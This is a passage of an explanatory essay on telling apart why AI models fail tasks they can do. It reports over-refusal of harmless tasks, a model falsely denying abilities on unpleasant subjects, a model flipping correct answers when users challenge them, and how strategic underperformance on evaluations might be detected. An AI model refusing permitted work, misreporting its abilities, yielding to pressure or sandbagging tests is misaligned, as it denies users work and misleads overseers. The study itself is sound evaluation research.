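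A judgment that models lack an ability can also become outdated quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below its "High" level for speeding up AI research, and in November it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level.

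### How much room to leave

No elicitation method reveals everything a model can do, so developers need a safety margin between the score they measure and the score that would be dangerous. Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation if the margin is large enough to cover the capabilities that elicitation misses.

Suppose tests on locked models show that a method nearly always recovers at least 80% of a model's full score. A new model that scores 60% after the same treatment could then have a full score as high as 75%. If the danger level is 80%, the developer can say with some confidence that the model is below it. If the danger level is 70%, the developer can't say that, even though the measured score is 10 points lower. If nobody has measured how much the method misses, a measured score 10 or 20 points below the danger level may not show that the model's full score is below it too.

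A developer without enough margin can stop claiming that the model is too weak. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It tightened security around the model before its tests were conclusive, and in September it concluded that the model had reached that level.

Developers can also avoid basing their whole case on inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models by claiming they are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and lists as a limitation that they may be better at it than Anthropic believes. Its other claims are about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Those claims can still hold if the tests missed a skill, but they need evidence about what the model tends to do and how well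 the safeguards work.

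## If the skill was there, why was it not used?

Proof that a model had a skill doesn't explain why it failed to use it. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a rental contract, and the summary leaves out a large penalty for moving out early. When the user asks about penalties, the model finds the clause at once, so it could read the contract well enough. Under the Codex definition, the omission counts as misalignment if the model could also tell that the user wanted the clause in the summary. But there are at least five explanations for the omission, and a different observation would favour each:

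| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model misread the task | It includes the clause once the user states the request more clearly, without mentioning penalties |
| It has a different standard for a good answer | It understands the request and can tell which of two summaries has the clause, but rates the other one as better |
| Training taught it to avoid the subject | It leaves out clauses on sensitive subjects but includes equally obscure ones on harmless subjects |
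| It is underperforming strategically | Its omissions depend on what it expects to follow from a good or bad result |
| The omission was a random error | Most of the summaries it writes from the same prompt include the clause |

Only some of these explanations involve a wrong objective, and more than one can be true of the same failure.

### Did the model misread the task?

In a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier. A 2026 forum post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes testing for this by repeating the instruction just before the model decides. If that fixes the failure, the model had probably lost track. If it doesn't, the researcher gives the model a way to ask for more information, in case it never had what it needed. The post attributes any remaining failures to faulty values.

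Nobody seems to have run this test as proposed. Its last step is not justified, because the remaining failures could also come from inability. Repeating an instruction also makes it more prominent, which might change the behaviour of a model that already understood it but gave it little weight.

Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate small mazes. They trained probes to read the model's rough map of its own position and the goal's from its internal activity. Its moves were broadly consistent with these maps. A wrong move that fits a wrong map suggests the model was mistaken about the maze, but if the map is correct, the move needs some other explanation.

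In one version of the maze, the researchers added a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key was at most a distraction, though someone who saw only the wasted moves might conclude that the model was trying to collect keys.

### Refusals that look like inability

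Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) describes how Claude 3 Sonnet, an early model, sometimes denied having an ability it had. The researchers asked whether it could draw various things in ASCII art, which makes pictures out of text characters. They told it to set morality aside and say only whether it was "physically" able to. It said it could draw a cat, and then drew one. When they asked about a bomb, it replied that it couldn't create visual art with ASCII characters or any other medium. It also said it could draw a mango and a person skiing, but not tear gas or a person bullying someone.

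About three quarters of the pairs tested split this way. The model never denied that it could draw the pleasant subject in a pair while admitting that it could draw the unpleasant one.

The cat shows that the general denial was false, and the one-sided pattern is good evidence that the subject affected the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model was concealing something. Anthropic points out that the word "physically" may have made the model unsure of its own abilities, so that its reaction to the subject decided the answer. The denial would then be the result of confusion, though some aversion to unpleasant subjects would still be needed to explain why the confusion always went the same way. Repeating the questions without "physically", and then asking the model to draw, would help show whether it was confused or concealing something.

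The same post gives an example where misreading and avoidance are harder to separate. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no internet access, but when the researchers asked it to search GitHub for projects about "delicious fish", it produced a list. When they asked about "rotten fish", it said it couldn't search GitHub directly. The denial was true, but the model had interpreted "search" more loosely for the more pleasant subject. Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often its models behave like this, or why.

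Refusal rates across many questions can provide firmer evidence. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to take on various personas and do three harmless tasks. On average, they refused 1.37% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.64% when rating politeness and 14.68% when rating offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, individual models refused between 0% and 87.36% of the time. Rating an offensive remark isn't obviously harder than working out what a sentence implies, so trained caution about the subject explains the higher refusal rate better than inability does.

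Researchers can also change how a model refuses without changing what it can do. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) altered the refusals in models' safety-training data to reduce unnecessary refusals and found negligible differences on six standard ability tests.

Researchers can check whether a model has the skill for a task it refused by comparing the refusal with the model's results when it does try. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for those results, according to several studies cited in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which sorts refusals into those where the model can't comply and those where it shouldn't. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each of a set of arithmetic puzzles and counted a puzzle as solvable if the model got it right more than half the time. At least on these puzzles, which contained nothing sensitive, Qwen3-32B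 attempted unsolvable ones (20% of cases) more often than it refused solvable ones (3.4%).

### A different idea of a good answer

The most detailed evidence about differing standards comes from a test of how models respond to people in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) scored 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. Each conversation has its own weighted list of criteria for a good reply, such as naming a specific crisis service. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best met 88.4%. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one for directing the person to help in 35.3% of cases, though in most of those cases it offered some route to human help.

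An omission looks the same whether a model couldn't do better or saw no need to. To separate these possibilities, Rein and colleagues went back to 22 of the models with replies that the models had written months earlier. They used 120 conversations, chosen to represent the different kinds of crisis, age groups and stages. For each missed criterion they examined, they paired the model's old reply with a clinician's reply that met it, then asked the model two questions:

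- Which is the better message to send? The prompt didn't mention the criterion or reveal who had written each reply, and the order was random.
- Which reply meets this criterion? This time the prompt included the criterion word for word.

The results cover 3,687 missed criteria from 21 models:

| What the model did | Share of missed criteria, by weight |
|---|---|
| Identified the reply that met the criterion, but did not prefer it | 85.0% |
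| Preferred that reply and named what its own had lacked | 7.1% |
| Preferred that reply without naming what its own had lacked | 3.9% |
| Could not tell which reply met the criterion | 4.1% |

The models could therefore nearly always tell the two replies apart once they knew what to look for. A model that can't tell them apart will still guess correctly about half the time, so the true share of such cases may be closer to 8% than 4.1%, which is still small.

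To check whether the models were competent judges, Rein and colleagues gave each one 32 pairs in which one reply was deliberately weak. All but one model chose the better reply at least 90.6% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick did so only 65.6% of the time, so they left it out of the results. When they repeated the preference question, the models gave the same verdict in 98.8% of conversations, and swapping the order of the replies changed 5.9% of verdicts. They also set aside 235 results that were unstable, depended on the order of the replies or contradicted each other.

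Length had some effect. The models preferred the clinician's reply in 5.3% of cases when it was shortest relative to their own and in 15.8% when it was longest. But when the two replies were within 20% of each other in length, the models still preferred their own in 92.8% of cases.

The clinician's style mattered more. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with one from another model that met the same criterion, preference for the alternative rose from 10.4% to 34.0%. The 85.0% is therefore an upper limit on how often the models really disagreed with the criterion. The question also covered whole messages, so a model might approve of naming a crisis service but dislike the rest of the reply.

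The models' reasons are better evidence of a different standard, although a model's account of its own choice isn't always reliable. The models argued that leaving something out had been right in 39.4% of their explanations about directing the person to help and 33.6% of those about calming the situation, but in only 5.3% of those about compassion. Rein and colleagues don't say that the models were wrong, because their study wasn't designed to answer that clinical question. The clinicians also disagreed with one another at times, most of all about whether a reply had recognised the crisis, because it was unclear whether the reply had to name the person's distress or could show recognition indirectly.

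The researchers warn that these results don't explain why the original replies left things out. Choosing the better of two replies is easier than writing one. They took 300 conversations in which the model had preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own lacked, gave it back its own description of what was missing, and asked it to write a new reply. The new reply met the missed criterion only 53.2% of the time. The test didn't include the 85.0% of cases where models didn't prefer the clinician's reply, so it doesn't show whether they could have written a suitable one there. A useful next experiment would be to give a model the missed criterion in those cases and ask for a rewrite.

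Some failures on the test probably had nothing to do with a model's standards or skill. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, including 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. In 46 conversations, all three attempts came back blank at the same points, even though the model's real answers varied from run to run. The blanks typically arrived in 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for a real answer. This pattern suggests that an automatic filter was blocking the replies, though the researchers couldn't tell which part of the system contained it.

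### Naming a flaw and then ignoring it

A model can also fail to act on something it has just pointed out. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when evidence supports a causal claim. In one case, golfers who use a certain ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and stronger training routines. A good answer includes the point that the scores don't show that the ball helps, and a question about whether anyone has compared players of similar skill.

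In 1,000 such cases, five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified the flaw 77% to 91% of the time. But they then gave an answer that ignored the flaw in more than half of the cases where they had found it, which is 48% to 55% of all cases.

These models did not necessarily know better. They may have interpreted the question as asking whether the claim was likely to be true, which a poorly supported claim can still be. They may have been unable to work out what the flaw implied for the answer. Or they may mention possible flaws out of habit. Sound studies can help test the last explanation, because a model that objects out of habit will object to those too. In a different part of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 60% of valid causal claims. To test the first two explanations, a researcher could show the model its own diagnosis and ask only whether the evidence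 establishes the claim.

Geng and colleagues also tested what happens when someone challenges a model's answer. On 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 96.7% of the time at first but only 27.3% after the challenge. It abandoned 75.2% of its correct answers and corrected all of its wrong ones, so it seems to have changed its answers mostly because someone had challenged them. A tendency to agree with the user explains this much better than inability does, since the model had just given the correct answers it abandoned. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.2, whose accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%.

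### Skills that work separately but not together

Another way to detect an unused skill is to test the parts of a task separately and calculate how well the model should do on the whole. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

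goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's actual average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its skills. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of its skills would give 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the little skill it has.

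In the experiment, the model could measure each block any number of times, but a single measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, that is an error of 0.8 cm, which averaging four measurements reduces to 0.4 cm. The researchers first had each model do nothing but estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built with errors of that size to estimate R*.

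All eight models tested, which were available in early 2025, took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than their skills allowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level predicted from its separate skills.

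These results are fairly strong evidence of unused skill. The researchers checked whether the longer text of the larger task could explain the drop, and it couldn't. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests a stable tendency. But a model may have each skill without knowing how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues found that models nearly always had the right plan, although on three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

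The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be doing what that training rewarded. A low score therefore shows that the model didn't fully use its skills for the stated goal, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing another one.

### Random errors and deliberate ones

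Random errors are easier to identify than most other causes because they tend to cancel out. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority answer from 25 tries will be right about 85% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 15%. Repetition helps with chance errors and makes a consistent mistake more obvious. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

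The forum post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* criticises Hägele and colleagues for treating consistent errors as pursuit of the wrong objective. It argues that their small models made consistent errors at a task they weren't yet good at. The researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

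Inconsistent answers may also be deliberate. A commenter on the post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. Similarly, a model could appear mediocre on purpose by failing a different set of questions each time.

Strategic underperformance is hard to identify from behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or fail a safety test, when that is useful to it. Researchers can look for this by keeping the questions the same and changing what the model expects to happen as a result of its score. But a model that does worse whenever it seems to be taking a test of dangerous skills isn't necessarily following a plan. *Won't vs. Can't* suggests it could be imitating people, who generally act more harmless when someone is evaluating them.

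A better test would use two versions of the same prompt, one in which a high score leads to deployment and one in which a low score does. A model that adjusts its score to be deployed should do well in the first version and badly in the second. A model imitating cautious people should do badly in both. Even then, the prompt may have suggested the strategy, and a model that doesn't believe the prompt may not change its behaviour.

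### Is "wrong objective" one diagnosis?

"Wrong objective" covers several different problems. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + difference between the training objective and the intended one

In the rental example, the people who rated summaries during training may have preferred short, cheerful ones. If so, the model is doing what training rewarded when it leaves out the penalty, and the developer has to change the ratings. Or the raters may have rewarded summaries that mentioned penalties, but the model may have learned to mention only those near the beginning of a contract. In that case the ratings were right, and the developer needs more varied examples.

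Developers want models to refuse some requests, so a model that refuses to answer a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one has learned a useful rule and applied it too widely. If the user and the model have different standards, as in DistressBench, someone first has to decide whose standard is better. Misreading and random error don't require a wrong objective.

It is therefore more useful to say what the model did instead of the task, and under what conditions, than to say that its objective was wrong. Others can test a claim like "it leaves out bad news when the user seems anxious," and the claim also gives the developer a better idea of what to fix.

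### Does a fix show that the objective changed?

A score can rise without any improvement in the model's answers. On DistressBench, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 69.4%, but Fable 5.1 returned far fewer blank replies. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%, lower than Fable 5's 74.9%.

Even when the answers improve, the old tendency may remain in untested situations. Researchers have studied this in models with emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, such as insecure code, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples suppressed the problem, even when the examples came from a different subject. According to the paper, this may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

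*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how such a fix can be incomplete. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training, the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still low, but GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in the same test before either round of training. The later training had evidently weakened the tendency a lot without removing it.

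Fine-tuning can also teach a habit that is right in one setting and wrong in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example showed behaviour that was appropriate in its own context, but the models carried that behaviour over to contexts where it was inappropriate. This raised their rate of misaligned answers on gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

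Two models can also learn different lessons from the same fix. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models given the same fine-tuning could still adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. We therefore can't tell what objective a model learned from a developer's corrections just by looking at the examples used.

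To find out, the developer has to test cases where the possible objectives lead to different behaviour. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the rental model on summaries that mention penalties, and it starts to include them. It may have learned to tell tenants what they would regret not knowing, or only to look for the word "penalty". It would help to test the model on a contract that lets the landlord enter without notice and charges a one-cent penalty for returning a key late, because a model that only looks for the word would probably mention the penalty and leave out the landlord's right to enter.
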